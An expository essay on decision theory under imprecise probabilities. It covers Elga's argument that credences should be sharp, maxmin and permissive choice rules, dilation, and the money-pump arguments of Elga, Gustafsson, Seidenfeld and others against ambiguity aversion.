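A maxmin chooser who accepts trades that leave them indifferent can give away something that could only have helped them. Suppose the credal set contains every distribution, and the chooser owns a ticket that pays 1 if it rains and nothing otherwise. The ticket's lower expectation is 0, so the chooser is indifferent between keeping it and giving it away, and may give it away for nothing. This isn't a sure loss, because the ticket is worthless if it doesn't rain. Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, notes that the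 maxmin rule is notorious for allowing such choices. One could add a rule against them, though Chandler calls this somewhat ad hoc. A chooser who trades only for a strict improvement avoids the problem.

Both arguments assume that the chooser's credal set stays the same throughout. Suppose a chooser puts the probability of red between 0.6 and 0.8 and buys a red ticket for 0.5. Their range then shifts to between 0.1 and 0.3, and they sell the ticket for 0.4. Each trade was an improvement according to their beliefs at the time, but together the trades lose 0.1 whatever the color, so the immunity covers only choosers with fixed beliefs. This limit isn't specific to maxmin, since someone with a single probability that fell from 0.7 to 0.2 would make the same trades.

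### Elga's two bets

In *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, Elga (2010) argues that a perfectly rational person always has an exact probability. The argument uses bets that guarantee a gain, whereas a Dutch book guarantees a loss. In Elga's example, a stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste out of a bag, then a live jellyfish, then a travel-sized tube of toothpaste. It is natural to give a range for the probability that the next object will be toothpaste, say 10% to 80%, and many philosophers think the evidence supports nothing more exact.

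The argument uses two bets on a proposition H, such as "it will rain tomorrow". Bet A costs you $10 if H is true and wins you $15 if it is false. Bet B wins you $15 if H is true and costs you $10 if it is false. You know from the start that someone will offer you A and then immediately B, and that your opinion about H won't change in between. You care only about money, and you value each extra dollar equally. If you take both bets, you gain $5 for certain.

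Elga argues that a rational person will take at least one of the bets, though not necessarily both, because someone who is nearly sure of rain may reasonably prefer B alone. People with a single probability p for H always take at least one. The expected value of A is 15 − 25p, which is positive when p is below 0.6, and the expected value of B is 25p − 10, which is positive when p is above 0.4. Every p satisfies at least one of these conditions.

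Now let the probability of H range from 0.1 to 0.8. Bet A's lowest expectation is 15 − 25(0.8) = −5, when the probability is 0.8. Bet B's lowest expectation is 25(0.1) − 10 = −7.5, when the probability is 0.1. A maxmin chooser who values each bet separately refuses both and misses the guaranteed $5 from taking them together.

A person who turns down Elga's bets forgoes a guaranteed gain but does not suffer a sure loss. They keep what they had, however many times they refuse, and nobody makes money from them. Elga compares the forgone gain to the guaranteed loss in a Dutch book, and the arithmetic is the same with the sign reversed. But a bookmaker makes money from a Dutch book and can repeat it until the victim has nothing left.

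Refusing free money still seems foolish, and Elga's argument requires only that much. Elga admits he has no further argument for the premise and asks readers to picture someone who turns down both bets. But the philosopher Isaac Levi considered a similar case and concluded that a rational person need not judge both bets by the same distribution.

### What happens when the chooser looks ahead

The chooser who refused both bets knew that B was coming but ignored it. A sophisticated chooser predicts their own later choices and works backward from them. The table gives the lower expectation of what the chooser ends up with in each case.

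| | Then takes B | Then refuses B |
|---|---|---|
| Takes A | 5 | −5 |
| Refuses A | −7.5 | 0 |

At the second choice, a chooser who has taken A will also take B, since both bets together are worth 5 and A alone is worth −5. A chooser who has refused A will also refuse B, since B alone is worth −7.5 and refusing both is worth 0. The first choice is therefore between both bets, worth 5, and neither, worth 0. So the chooser takes A, then B, and collects the $5.

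Elga (2010) listed maxmin among the rules that allow people to refuse both bets. In *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, Elga (2012) withdrew that claim, using the same backward reasoning to conclude that the maxmin rule "escapes the criticisms" in the original paper. Elga credits an email correspondence with Seidenfeld, and adds that Nils-Eric Sahlin and Paul Weirich independently found the mistake. Elga also mentions a different problem with the rule, that it can lead people to pay to avoid relevant information.

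Chandler proves that the result doesn't depend on the numbers 0.1 and 0.8. Let a be the lowest probability of H in the credal set. If a is above 0.4, bet B has a positive lower expectation, so a chooser who refuses A will take B. If a is 0.4 or less, the chooser takes A. Refusing A is worth at most 0, because B has no positive expected value when H has probability a. Taking A is worth at least 5, because the chooser can then add B to guarantee 5, and will refuse B only if A alone has a lower expectation above 5. For instance, if the probabilities range from 0.1 to 0.3, A alone has a lower expectation of 7.5, so the chooser takes A and refuses B.

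This proof requires more of the chooser than Elga's original stipulations did. The chooser has to know their own beliefs, be sure that these won't change, be sure that they will follow the maxmin rule at the second choice, and remember whether they took A. Chandler considers these conditions fairly weak. But the chooser does need foresight to collect this sure gain, though not to avoid a sure loss. A myopic chooser never suffers a sure loss, but will refuse both of Elga's bets even while valuing whole holdings, because A looks bad to anyone who doesn't think about B.

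Chandler also questions whether Elga's premise follows from anything more basic, such as dominance, the principle that you shouldn't choose an option when another is better in every state. Taking both bets is better in every state than taking neither, but the person never chooses between those two options. They choose whether to take A, and later whether to take B, and the option they pick is never worse in every state than the alternative. Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, likewise argue that people with imprecise probabilities can make reasonable sequences of decisions, and that Elga reaches the opposite conclusion only by assuming too much about what rationality requires.

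### Elga's trilemma

The two bets were part of Elga's larger challenge to imprecise probabilities. If rational people can have them, there should be an acceptable rule for how they choose, and Elga argues that every candidate rule fails in one of three ways.

Some rules are too permissive. A popular one allows any option that has the highest expected value under at least one distribution in the credal set. With probabilities from 0.1 to 0.8, this rule allows a person to take or refuse each of A and B, and so to refuse both.

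Other rules are too strict. Someone could bet as though the probability of H were the midpoint of the range, 0.45. This person would pay up to exactly $45 for a ticket worth $100 if H is true. But if the evidence is too thin to fix an exact probability, it is strange that it should fix an exact price. (Elga later added that the midpoint rule is in even worse shape than this, because the philosopher Sarah Moss had found a case in which someone who follows it bets like nobody with a single probability.)

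The remaining rules tie choices together over time. Under the first, refusing A narrows your range to between 0.6 and 0.8, so you then want B. Elga replies that this rule makes people change their minds without evidence. For example, if you could reasonably wear either a rain poncho or a suede jacket, putting on the poncho would make you confident of rain. Under the second rule, refusing A commits you to a plan of taking B. Under the third, refusing A and then B is unacceptable as a sequence, although each refusal is acceptable by itself.

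Elga objects to the last two proposals with the example of Sally, who cares only about money. In one situation, she has refused A and is now considering B. In the other, she is considering B but was never offered A. Each choice has the same monetary consequences in both situations, and her beliefs about H are the same. So refusing B can't be irrational in the first situation but fine in the second. If Sally doesn't mind breaking a plan, Elga sees no reason for a rule against it.

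Maxmin passes Sally's test as Elga describes it. After refusing A, Sally compares −7.5 with 0 and refuses B. She does the same if B is the only bet on offer. Her answer changes only if she has accepted A. Mahtani (2016), in *Imprecise Probabilities and Unstable Betting Behaviour*, finds no inconsistency in this change, because B is risky on its own but guarantees a profit for someone who already holds A.

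B can be worth more to Sally if she already holds a bet that it offsets, even though B adds the same amounts to her wealth whether or not she holds A. This couldn't happen if she had a single probability and valued every dollar equally, because the expected value of two bets together would be the sum of their separate expected values. Lower expectations don't add up this way, as the red and black tickets showed. A critic could still object that existing bets should never matter, since B's payoffs are the same either way. That position is coherent, but it rejects hedging against unknown odds, which is central to the maxmin rule. It therefore assumes that maxmin is wrong and can't help to prove it.

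The complaint about strict rules is harder to answer, because maxmin also sets exact prices. Someone with a range of 0.1 to 0.8 will pay at most $10 for the $100 ticket and will issue one for no less than $80. If an exact price of $45 is a problem, so are these. Sud (2013), in *A forward looking decision rule for imprecise credences*, states the requirement more carefully. A rule fails only if some single probability would permit exactly the same choices in every decision problem. Maxmin meets this version because no single probability gives a highest buying price of $10 and a lowest selling price of $80.

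### Rules that leave more choices open

Many philosophers who favor imprecise probabilities dislike maxmin because it always gives a definite answer, apart from ties. They want people with thin evidence to be free to accept or refuse a bet. This freedom has worse consequences than Elga's example suggests. Under the permissive rule, someone whose probability for H ranges from 0.1 to 0.8 may pay 0.7 for a ticket worth 1 if H is true, since the ticket is worth 0.8 under one distribution. They may then sell it for 0.2, since it is worth only 0.1 under another. They lose 0.5 for certain, without any change in their beliefs. So a person who follows the permissive rule one bet at a time can be Dutch-booked, while a maxmin chooser can't.

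Chandler shows that the permissive rule and two even looser ones still allow a person who looks ahead to refuse both of Elga's bets, even with every extra assumption used in the maxmin proof. If the rule allows either answer to B, the person has no definite later choice to reason back from.

Sud offers a repair based on admissible sequences of choices, which are those that at least one distribution in the credal set ranks at the top. In Elga's case, the admissible sequences are taking A alone, taking B alone, and taking both. Sud's rule, Forward Looking, is to avoid an option that might lead to an inadmissible sequence when another option is certain not to. If you refuse A, you might go on to refuse B, which would complete an inadmissible sequence. If you take A, the sequence will be admissible whatever you do about B. So you take A, and are then free to take or refuse B. The rule depends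 only on present and future choices, so Sally can treat B the same way in both of her situations. Sud proves that the rule works for any finite series of two-way choices between bets on a single proposition.

This argument fails when each choice has three options, as Sud's game show example demonstrates. The contestant picks one of doors 1 to 3, then one of doors 4 to 6, and receives the sum of the two payoffs. The payoffs depend on whether a proposition q is true. The contestant has no idea whether it is, so the credal set contains every probability distribution over q and not-q.

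| Door | If q is true | If q is false |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 5 |
| 2 | 5 | 10 |
| 3 | 8 | 7 |
| 4 | 4 | −4 |
| 5 | −4 | 4 |
| 6 | 2 | 2 |

Doors 1 and 5 together pay 5 or 9, which is worse in both states than the 7 or 12 from doors 2 and 6. Whichever door the contestant chooses first, some second door makes a similarly bad combination, and the permissive rule allows all three remaining doors at the second stage. So the contestant can't rule out a bad combination by choosing the first door carefully. Sud concludes that Elga's argument still works against permissive rules when it uses this more elaborate example.

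In the game show, door 6 gives a maxmin chooser the highest guaranteed total whichever door comes first: 7 after door 1, 7 after door 2 and 9 after door 3. The chooser therefore picks door 3, then door 6, and gets at least 9. More generally, as long as beliefs are fixed, the maxmin rule ranks all possible final holdings in a single order that stays the same from one choice to the next. A chooser who looks ahead always ends up with a holding at the top of that order, so no other available holding can be better in every state.

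In *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, a July 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Grilo (2026) summarized Elga's argument and endorsed its conclusion. In the comments, Michael St Jules defended imprecise probabilities with reasoning close to Sud's. If you take A, you have no chance of ending up with neither bet, and if you refuse it, you have some chance. Taking A is better whenever the two choices are comparable, and St Jules proposes to ignore the cases where they aren't. Grilo objected that imprecise probabilities were supposed to leave A optional. St Jules answered that they do when A is the only bet on offer, but needn't do so in every situation.

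That answer seems right, but ignoring the other cases is a substantial step. Someone who takes A and then refuses B loses $10 if H is true, and would then have been better off with neither bet. The argument favors A only if we decide that such comparisons don't count. A maxmin chooser doesn't need this step, because they can compare any two holdings.

### Can people predict their own choices?

Mahtani doubts that the people for whom philosophers invented imprecise probabilities can reason backward. Suppose someone offers you, for 45 cents, a ticket that pays $1 if it rains in London at midday on some date years from now. You may well waver, and whichever answer you give, you could easily have given the other. Mahtani considers this wavering typical of imprecise probabilities. If your range is 0.1 to 0.8, she expects you to waver at any price between 10 and 80 cents. Once you have refused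 A, taking B amounts to paying $10 for a ticket that pays $25 if H is true, or 40 cents per dollar of payout. That price is well inside the range, so you can't tell beforehand whether you would take B, which you would need to know to reason backward.

A maxmin chooser doesn't waver like this, though people plausibly do. Under the rule, a person with this range refuses to buy at 40 cents on the dollar, because they will pay no more than 10. A program that follows the rule can work out its later choices exactly. Mahtani objects that a defender who answers Elga in this way has to take maxmin literally, as what rational people actually do, and so gives up the wavering that made imprecise probabilities attractive. People who waver also lose the protection against Dutch books, since they might buy at 70 cents on one whim and sell at 20 on another.

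Mahtani also disagrees with Elga. If rational people never waver over a range of prices, then almost everyone is irrational, and in the everyday sense, because turning down both bets is foolish in that sense.

### Where the immunity stops

In the forum thread on Grilo's post, the commenter simon shared an analysis, written with the AI model Claude, that connects Elga's argument to a theorem the economist Peter Hammond published in 1988. Hammond places three conditions on how people choose in a decision tree, a diagram of successive choices and chance events. First, their behavior depends only on the consequences of the available plans. Second, they carry out the plans they start with. Third, they choose at any point as they would if the tree began there. Anyone who meets all three conditions in every finite tree behaves like an expected-utility maximizer with a single probability distribution.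 According to the comment, defenders of imprecise probabilities therefore have to give up one of the conditions, and Sally's case is really an argument for the third.

Yet in the tree for Elga's two bets, a maxmin chooser who looks ahead satisfies all three. The plan with the highest lower expectation is to take both bets, the chooser carries it out, and the choice about B depends only on the final payoffs still available. The conflict with Hammond's theorem must come from other trees, in which the chooser learns something about H between choices. Learning it changes the credal set, so the chain of inequalities that protected the chooser's holdings may no longer hold.

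## Money pumps that work when news arrives between choices

Let H be the proposition that a fair coin will land heads on its next toss, and let U be a proposition that is unrelated to the toss and that you have little evidence about, such as that life exists on a particular distant planet. A maxmin chooser gives H a probability of 0.5 and U a range from 0.25 to 0.75. A ticket that pays 1 if H is true is therefore worth 0.5 to this chooser, and a ticket that pays 1 if U is true is worth 0.25.

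Let S be the proposition that H and U have the same truth value. After the toss, a referee who knows whether H and U are true announces only whether S is true. If it is, the ticket on heads pays exactly when U is true, and if not, it pays exactly when U is false. Either way, a bet with known odds has become a bet with unknown odds, and the chooser could have predicted this before the announcement.

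### What the announcement does to the ticket on heads

The chooser updates prior by prior, which means conditioning every distribution in the credal set on the news. If a distribution gives U probability u, it gives probability 0.5u to H and U both being true, and 0.5(1 − u) to both being false. These add up to 0.5 whatever u is, so the announcement doesn't count for or against any of the distributions, and all of them stay in the set.

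Given S, the probability of heads is 0.5u divided by 0.5, which is u. Given not-S, it is 1 − u. The probability of U remains u in both cases, because a fair coin is as likely to match U as to miss it, whether or not U is true.

| Probability of U | Heads, before the news | Heads, after S | Heads, after not-S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
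| Lowest value | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The distribution that makes heads least likely after S makes it most likely after not-S. Before the announcement, the two cases balance out under each distribution, so heads is worth 0.5. Afterwards, the chooser again uses the worst distribution, which is different in each case. Seidenfeld and Larry Wasserman analyzed this effect, called dilation, in 1993. Even when nobody is betting, it seems odd that the chooser values the ticket at 0.5 today while knowing that they will value it at 0.25 tomorrow, whatever the referee announces. In 2009 the philosopher Roger White used a coin tied to an uncertain proposition to argue that such predictable changes of opinion are a defect in imprecise probabilities.

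Someone with a single probability can't be in this position. The expected value they give a ticket today is the average of its expected values after the two announcements, weighted by the probability of each. If U has probability 0.4, for example, heads has probability 0.4 after S and 0.6 after not-S, and these average to 0.5. So if the heads ticket is better than the U ticket today, it must still be better after at least one of the announcements. Catonini and Lanzani (2022) prove a broader result about people with a single probability who are offered a new bet after each discovery. Such a person avoids accepting bets that together lose in every state if and only if they update their previous belief by Bayes' rule, even if their model of the discoveries is misspecified. The maxmin chooser also uses Bayes' rule, on each distribution separately, but this isn't enough to rule out a sure loss.

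### Choosers who don't look ahead

Elga and Gustafsson give one money pump for naive and myopic choosers and another for sophisticated ones. In the first, the chooser starts with a ticket on U and 0.01 in cash. Before the announcement, a trader offers to swap both for a ticket on heads and a debt of 0.01. After the announcement, the trader offers to swap the ticket on heads and the debt for a ticket on U alone.

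| Holding | Value before the news | Value after either announcement |
|---|---|---|
| U ticket plus 0.01 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| Heads ticket minus 0.01 | 0.49 | 0.24 |
| U ticket | 0.25 | 0.25 |

A myopic chooser accepts the first trade because 0.49 is more than 0.26, and the second because 0.25 is more than 0.24. They start with a U ticket and 0.01 and end with only the U ticket, so they lose 0.01 whether or not U is true and however the coin lands. A naive chooser also makes both trades. They make the first because they plan to keep the heads ticket, then abandon that plan when the ticket loses half its value.

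This happens because the announcement changes the chooser's valuations between the trades. It couldn't happen if the chooser's beliefs stayed fixed. The trader gains 0.01 in every state and can know as little about U as the chooser does, provided that the referee makes the announcement.

These pumps can also take much more than 0.01. Suppose a myopic chooser has only a U ticket, worth 0.25. The trader offers to swap it for a heads ticket and a debt of 0.245, which are together worth 0.255. The chooser accepts. After the announcement, the ticket and debt are together worth only 0.005, so the chooser also agrees to swap them for the U ticket and a debt of 0.24, together worth 0.01. The chooser now has the original ticket back but is 0.24 poorer. The chooser's range for U is still 0.25 to 0.75, so the trader can toss a new coin and start again. After five rounds, the chooser has a ticket that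 pays at most 1 and a debt of 1.20.

### Choosers who do

A sophisticated chooser refuses the first trade because they can see that taking the heads ticket would eventually leave them with a plain U ticket worth 0.25, when they already have something worth 0.26. Gustafsson's 2022 book *Money-Pump Arguments* argues that foresight blocks the standard money pump, but that other versions work on people who have it.

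In the version for sophisticated choosers, the chooser starts with the heads ticket minus 0.01. If they do nothing, the referee will make the announcement, and the trader will then offer to swap their ticket for a plain U ticket. Before the announcement, the trader offers to cancel both it and the later swap for a fee.

The chooser reasons backward. After either announcement, they would value their holding at 0.24 and the U ticket at 0.25, so they would make the exchange. If they refuse to pay the fee, they will therefore end up with the U ticket, which is worth 0.25 now. If they pay a fee of c, they keep the heads ticket minus 0.01 and minus c, which is worth 0.49 − c. They will therefore pay any fee below 0.24. If they had turned down every offer, they would have kept the same heads ticket and paid no fee, so they are worse off by the fee in every state.

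Economists call this way of choosing consistent planning. *Dynamic choice under ambiguity* (Siniscalchi, 2011) traces it to Robert Strotz's work in the 1950s and notes that people usually interpret it as a game between one person's several selves. Today's self pays, say, 0.23 to stop tomorrow's self from making a trade that today's self dislikes. The paper also shows how to describe consistent planning without several selves, using only one person's preferences over decision trees. Someone with a single probability never needs to pay to block a later trade, since they can listen to free news and, at worst, carry on as they would have without it.

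Neither pump works on everyone. A myopic chooser in the second pump won't pay the fee, because 0.48 is less than 0.49 and they don't think about what comes next. After the announcement, they exchange the heads ticket for the U ticket. The exchange may turn out well or badly, depending on the coin and on U, but it isn't worse in every state. So the trader has to know which kind of chooser they face.

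The harm to a sophisticated maxmin chooser also has a limit. Suppose the chooser starts with nothing, updates prior by prior and may refuse every offer. At the last choice they can stop trading, so if they hold nothing by then, they never choose something worth less than zero to them. Just before the last announcement, the expected value of their final holdings under each distribution is an average of their expected values after the possible announcements. If none of those is below zero, the average isn't either. The same step works all the way back to the beginning. It works even if the chooser has taken on debts along the way, because at each choice they compare whole holdings and can fall back on refusing everything from the start.

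That last claim needs care, since a chooser who has already bought a ticket can't always return to zero. But a sophisticated chooser can foresee this before buying it. At the first choice, they can guarantee zero by refusing everything, so working backward shows that refusing leads to something worth at least zero. They accept an offer only if it leads to something at least as good. The final result therefore has a lower expectation of at least zero, so it can't be negative in every state. The chooser in the second pump could lose 0.23 for certain relative to what they held, but they started with a risky ticket. Nobody can take a sophisticated chooser from nothing to a sure loss in this way. This could happen to the myopic chooser who went through five rounds, because they could have started by buying the U ticket for 0.24.

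### The argument without probabilities

Elga and Gustafsson state everything in terms of preferences, without assuming the maxmin rule or even that people's uncertainty takes the form of a credal set. They do this so that the argument will also cover theories nobody has thought of yet.

The argument's first premise is ambiguity aversion. The person prefers betting on H to betting on U, and betting against H to betting against U, where all four bets have the same two prizes. H can be any proposition the person would rather bet on than U, whichever side they take, even if its odds aren't perfectly known like those of a coin toss. Swapping the labels H and U describes someone who seeks ambiguity, so the argument applies to them too.

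The person's preferences are complete and transitive, both before and after any news. Completeness means that for any two acts, the person likes one at least as much as the other. Their tastes in prizes don't change over time, and the person knows all this and which choices they will face.

The remaining premise about preferences, Learning Elimination, is that once you learn something, payoffs in the states it rules out no longer matter to you. Suppose a lottery draws one number from 1 to 500, and you learn that the winning number was either 5 or 18. You can now compare two tickets by looking only at what they pay for 5 and for 18. This seems right however little you know about how the lottery works.

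Learning Elimination is about preferences after news has arrived, while Savage's similar-sounding sure-thing principle is about preferences before any news. Under the sure-thing principle, if two acts have the same payoff as each other whenever some proposition is true, your preference between them shouldn't depend on what that shared payoff is. Ambiguity theorists reject this principle. Ellsberg's choices violate it, so anyone who assumes it is assuming that Ellsberg's choosers are wrong. A maxmin chooser who updates prior by prior does satisfy Learning Elimination, because every distribution in their new credal set gives the excluded states a probability of zero.

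Elga and Gustafsson derive a contradiction between the person's earlier and later preferences by using the proposition S, that H and U have the same truth value. Suppose first that the person learns S. A bet on H then pays the same as a bet on U in every remaining state, so by Learning Elimination the person is indifferent between them. For the same reason, the person is indifferent between a bet against H and a bet against U, so neither of the person's original preferences remains.

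Now suppose they learn not-S. H is then true exactly when U is false, so a bet against U is the same as a bet on H, and a bet against H is the same as a bet on U. This reduces the four bets to two, and by completeness the person likes one of them at least as much as the other.

If they like the bet that wins when U is true at least as much as the bet that wins when H is true, they no longer prefer betting on H to betting on U. If they like the bet that wins when H is true at least as much as the other, they no longer prefer betting against H to betting against U, because betting against U now wins when H is true. Either way, one of the two original preferences fails both after S and after not-S. Elga and Gustafsson call this an anticipated preference reversal: the person prefers X to Y now, but knows they will like Y at least as much as X whatever the referee announces. The maxmin chooser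 with the coin loses both preferences, since all four bets are worth 0.25 after either announcement.

Learning Elimination covers only propositions the person takes seriously, which leaves a gap in the argument. If someone didn't care what happens when S is false, Learning Elimination wouldn't constrain how they respond to not-S. The original preferences rule out ignoring either S or not-S. Someone who ignored the states where S is false would be indifferent between betting on H and betting on U, but the person in the argument prefers one. Someone who ignored the states where S is true would treat a bet on H as a bet against U, and a bet on U as a bet against H. If they preferred betting on H to betting on U, they would also prefer betting against U to betting against H, which is the reverse of the original preference.

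### From a reversal to a pump

A trader needs small penalties to turn a reversal into a money pump. Elga and Gustafsson assume that you always prefer an act to the same act with a penalty attached, and that if you prefer X to Y, some penalty is small enough that you still prefer X to Y when it is attached to X. For the pump that works on naive and myopic choosers, they also assume that some bonus is small enough that you still prefer X to Y when it is attached to Y.

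The second assumption excludes people for whom ambiguity is only a tie-breaker, who prefer known odds when two bets are otherwise equal but wouldn't give up a penny to get them. Elga and Gustafsson don't count such people as ambiguity-sensitive, since they can behave just like someone with a single probability. Ellsberg's choosers would pay something for known odds, so the assumption covers them. Elga and Gustafsson extend the proof to a person who is indifferent between betting on H and on U but prefers a bet against H to a bet against U. This extension also assumes that an act becomes worse overall if it is made worse in every case where some proposition the person takes seriously is true.

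The rest follows the two pumps for the maxmin chooser, with X in place of the heads ticket and Y in place of the U ticket. A sophisticated person with X and a small penalty knows they would exchange it for Y after either announcement. So they accept a second small penalty to avoid the announcement, although they could have kept X with only the first penalty. A naive or myopic person with Y and a small bonus trades it for X with a small penalty, and then trades that for Y without the bonus.

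Earlier arguments about sophisticated choosers relied on full backward induction, which requires people to assume that they will choose rationally even at points they could reach only by choosing irrationally. The economist Ken Binmore objected that someone who has just made an irrational choice may well make another. Elga and Gustafsson's argument requires people to assume only that they will choose rationally at points they reach by choosing rationally. If the person pays to avoid the announcement, no choices remain. To show that the person will pay, Elga and Gustafsson suppose that the person rationally refuses, so that the later choices follow a rational one, and derive a contradiction.

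In 1961 Ellsberg denied that choices like the ones he described amount to "throwing away utility". Elga and Gustafsson reply that under very general conditions they do. They add that it takes a separate argument to show that being open to a money pump is irrational. Defenders of ambiguity aversion can also reject Learning Elimination or stick to plans made before the news. The argument doesn't cover people with incomplete preferences, such as those who follow the permissive rule in Elga's trilemma, but Gustafsson has separate money pumps for them.

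### Settling for less than a plan is worth

Seidenfeld (1988), in *Decision Theory Without “Independence” or Without “Ordering”*, compared two ways of loosening expected utility theory. One drops the requirement that people can rank every pair of options. The other drops independence, the condition that mixing two options with the same third option doesn't change which you prefer. Maxmin, a rule for ambiguity-averse people, violates independence because the third option can hedge one of the first two and not the other. Seidenfeld showed that sophisticated people, who look ahead to their later choices, can in the absence of independence end up with something they initially ranked below what a different sequence of choices would have secured.

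The coin gives a simple example. A maxmin chooser can take 0.10 now and leave, or wait for the referee's announcement and then either buy a ticket on heads for 0.35 or leave with nothing.

Before the announcement, the best plan is to wait and buy the ticket whatever the referee says. The plan's lower expectation is 0.5 − 0.35 = 0.15. But after either announcement, the chooser will value the ticket at only 0.25 and won't pay 0.35 for it. A sophisticated chooser foresees that waiting would leave them with nothing, so they take the 0.10, although a plan they valued at 0.15 was available.

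This objection is weaker than a money pump, because 0.10 in cash is better than the ticket if the coin lands tails. The chooser is 0.05 worse off only by their own earlier valuation. They would buy the ticket at 0.35 if they could do so straight away, and they would pay up to 0.05 more for a version of the game with no announcement.

Seidenfeld's general argument assumes stochastic dominance (a preference for better odds of better prizes) and a strong form of backward induction. It also assumes that if you rank two options equally, replacing one with the other at a later choice shouldn't affect whether an earlier plan is acceptable. In *Preference stability and substitution of indifferents*, Rabinowicz describes the natural complaint that this substitution premise begs the question against critics of independence, and notes that Seidenfeld replied with a separate proof of the premise.

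A naive chooser does worse in the same game. They turn down the 0.10 because they plan to buy the ticket, and then don't buy it. They end up with nothing in every state, when they could have had 0.10 for certain. *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature* (Al-Najjar and Weinstein, 2009) gives a similar example, in which a naive ambiguity-averse person makes a series of choices that is worse in every state than another series they could have made. In Al-Najjar and Weinstein's view, requiring people to be sophisticated "escapes the paradox of choosing dominated acts", as it does in the game above, where the sophisticated chooser takes the 0.10. But they also object that people who regard Ellsberg's choices as rational must accept an aversion to information. The trader in Elga and Gustafsson's second pump exploits that aversion.

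### Which of Hammond's conditions fails

The game with the 0.10 also shows how maxmin choosers break Hammond's three conditions on choices in a decision tree. If they had to choose a complete plan at the start, with no later decisions, they would plan to buy the ticket whatever the announcement, which is worth 0.15. In the tree, a sophisticated chooser takes 0.10 instead, so their behavior depends on the shape of the tree as well as on the consequences. A naive chooser makes the plan worth 0.15 but doesn't carry it out. Someone who bought the ticket after the announcement only because they had planned to would be making a choice they would reject if the tree began at that point.

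Breaking one of the conditions doesn't by itself cost anyone money, and whether it is irrational depends on how good the conditions are. In *What are the minimal requirements of rational choice?* (2010), the philosopher Katie Steele criticizes Hammond's argument and replaces it with one closer to a Dutch book over time, which Steele thinks serves Hammond's purpose better. Hammond has since recast the argument around a property called prerationality. Under further assumptions about continuity and how tastes vary between states, preferences have this property exactly when they maximize expected utility with no zero probabilities.

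Epstein and Le Breton (1993) prove a similar result in *Dynamically Consistent Beliefs must be Bayesian*. They start from a version of Savage's axioms that allows Ellsberg's choices because it omits the sure-thing principle. They then add dynamic consistency, the requirement that what you want to do in a future situation doesn't change when you get there. Together these conditions imply a single probability distribution. So an ambiguity-averse person who satisfies the other axioms must sometimes change their mind in a way they could have predicted, as the chooser does about paying 0.35 for the ticket. The proof uses another of Savage's axioms, that your choice of which event to bet on doesn't depend on the size of the prizes. Elga and Gustafsson don't need that axiom, and they supply the trades that make the change of mind costly. Epstein and Le Breton's result isn't limited to one type of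 chooser, because it concerns what people prefer at each time and not how they deal with the conflict.

### When the news is irrelevant

In all these cases the referee reveals something that connects the coin to U. But an announcement with no bearing on the unknown odds can also cause trouble. In *The Sequential Dominance Argument for the Independence Axiom of Expected Utility Theory*, Gustafsson (2020) develops an argument that Howard Raiffa published in 1968. It uses another of Ellsberg's urns, which contains 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown ratio. Suppose a maxmin chooser puts the probability of black between 1/6 and 1/2.

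Someone tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the chooser picks between a ticket on red for 0.01 and a free ticket on black. If it lands tails, they pick between a ticket on "black or yellow", also for 0.01, and a free ticket on "red or yellow". After heads, the ticket on red is worth about 0.33 to the chooser and the one on black about 0.17. After tails, the ticket on "black or yellow" is worth about 0.67 and the one on "red or yellow" about 0.5. The chooser therefore pays the 0.01 in either case, and would have paid almost 0.17.

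Before the toss, the plan of always taking the free ticket has a 0.5 probability of winning whatever the ball's color, because it wins on heads if the ball is black and on tails if the ball is red or yellow. The plan of always paying also has a 0.5 probability of winning for every color, but it costs 0.01. The first plan is therefore worth 0.50 and the second 0.49, yet the chooser follows the second.

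Gustafsson objects that the two plans offer the same odds, with a slightly worse prize under the one the chooser follows. That isn't a sure loss, because the chooser is glad to have paid if the coin lands heads and the ball is red. The case also differs from the pumps because the coin toss doesn't change the chooser's opinion of the urn. The coin serves as a hedge between the two free tickets only until it lands.

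Foresight doesn't help here, because the chooser has no decision to make until the coin has landed. Sophisticated, naive and myopic choosers all pay the 0.01. To get the plan worth 0.50, a chooser would have to settle on it before the toss and then take a ticket they by then like less than the alternative.

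## How defenders of ambiguity aversion answer the money pumps

The money pumps work only on an ambiguity-averse chooser who also meets other conditions. Depending on the version, the chooser must ignore payoffs in states that the news has ruled out, drop a plan once it stops looking best, know which announcements and offers are coming, or be able to rank any two holdings. Defenders of ambiguity aversion have rejected each of these conditions. Rejecting one usually stops the trader from guaranteeing a profit, but it tends to put the chooser at some other disadvantage.

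The coin game with the 0.10 is a good test case. The best plan at the start was to wait for the referee and then buy the heads ticket for 0.35, and that plan was worth 0.15. But once the referee has announced S (heads matches U) or not-S, a maxmin chooser who updates prior by prior won't buy the ticket, because the chance of heads now depends on U, whose probability still ranges from 0.25 to 0.75.

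### Counting the states that the news excludes

Buying the ticket whatever the referee announces is a hedge, because a low probability of U makes heads unlikely after S but likely after not-S. The chooser gives up the hedge because, on hearing S, they stop counting what the ticket would have been worth after not-S. They could keep counting it if they rejected Learning Elimination, the premise that payoffs in states ruled out by the news no longer matter. Economists call a similar premise consequentialism, and in 1989 Mark Machina argued that people who depart from expected utility should reject it.

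Eran Hanany and Peter Klibanoff turned this idea into rules for updating a credal set. Siniscalchi's *Two out of three ain't bad*, a 2009 reply to Al-Najjar and Weinstein, describes roughly how one of these rules works. The chooser first identifies the distributions in the set under which the original plan is the best one available, and finds the plan's lowest expected utility, given the news, among them. The chooser then keeps every distribution in the original set under which the plan's expected utility given the news is at least that high, conditions each on the news, and discards the rest.

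In the coin game, let u be the probability of U. Buying in both cases has an expected value of 0.15 whatever u is. Buying only after S has an expected value of 0.5(u − 0.35), and buying only after not-S has an expected value of 0.5(0.65 − u). Buying in both cases is therefore the best plan when u is between 0.35 and 0.65. After S the heads ticket is worth u, and the plan's lowest value over that range is 0.35 − 0.35 = 0. The chooser therefore discards every distribution with u below 0.35. The ticket is now worth at least 0.35, so the chooser can buy it as planned. After not-S, the chooser discards the distributions with u above 0.65 and can again buy as planned. The rule also stops the pump for naive and myopic choosers, because after not-S they keep the heads ticket that the trader wants back.

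But if the ticket had cost 0.30, the chooser would have discarded only the distributions with u below 0.30. So the chooser's opinion of U after the same announcement depends on the ticket's price, even though the price is not evidence about U.

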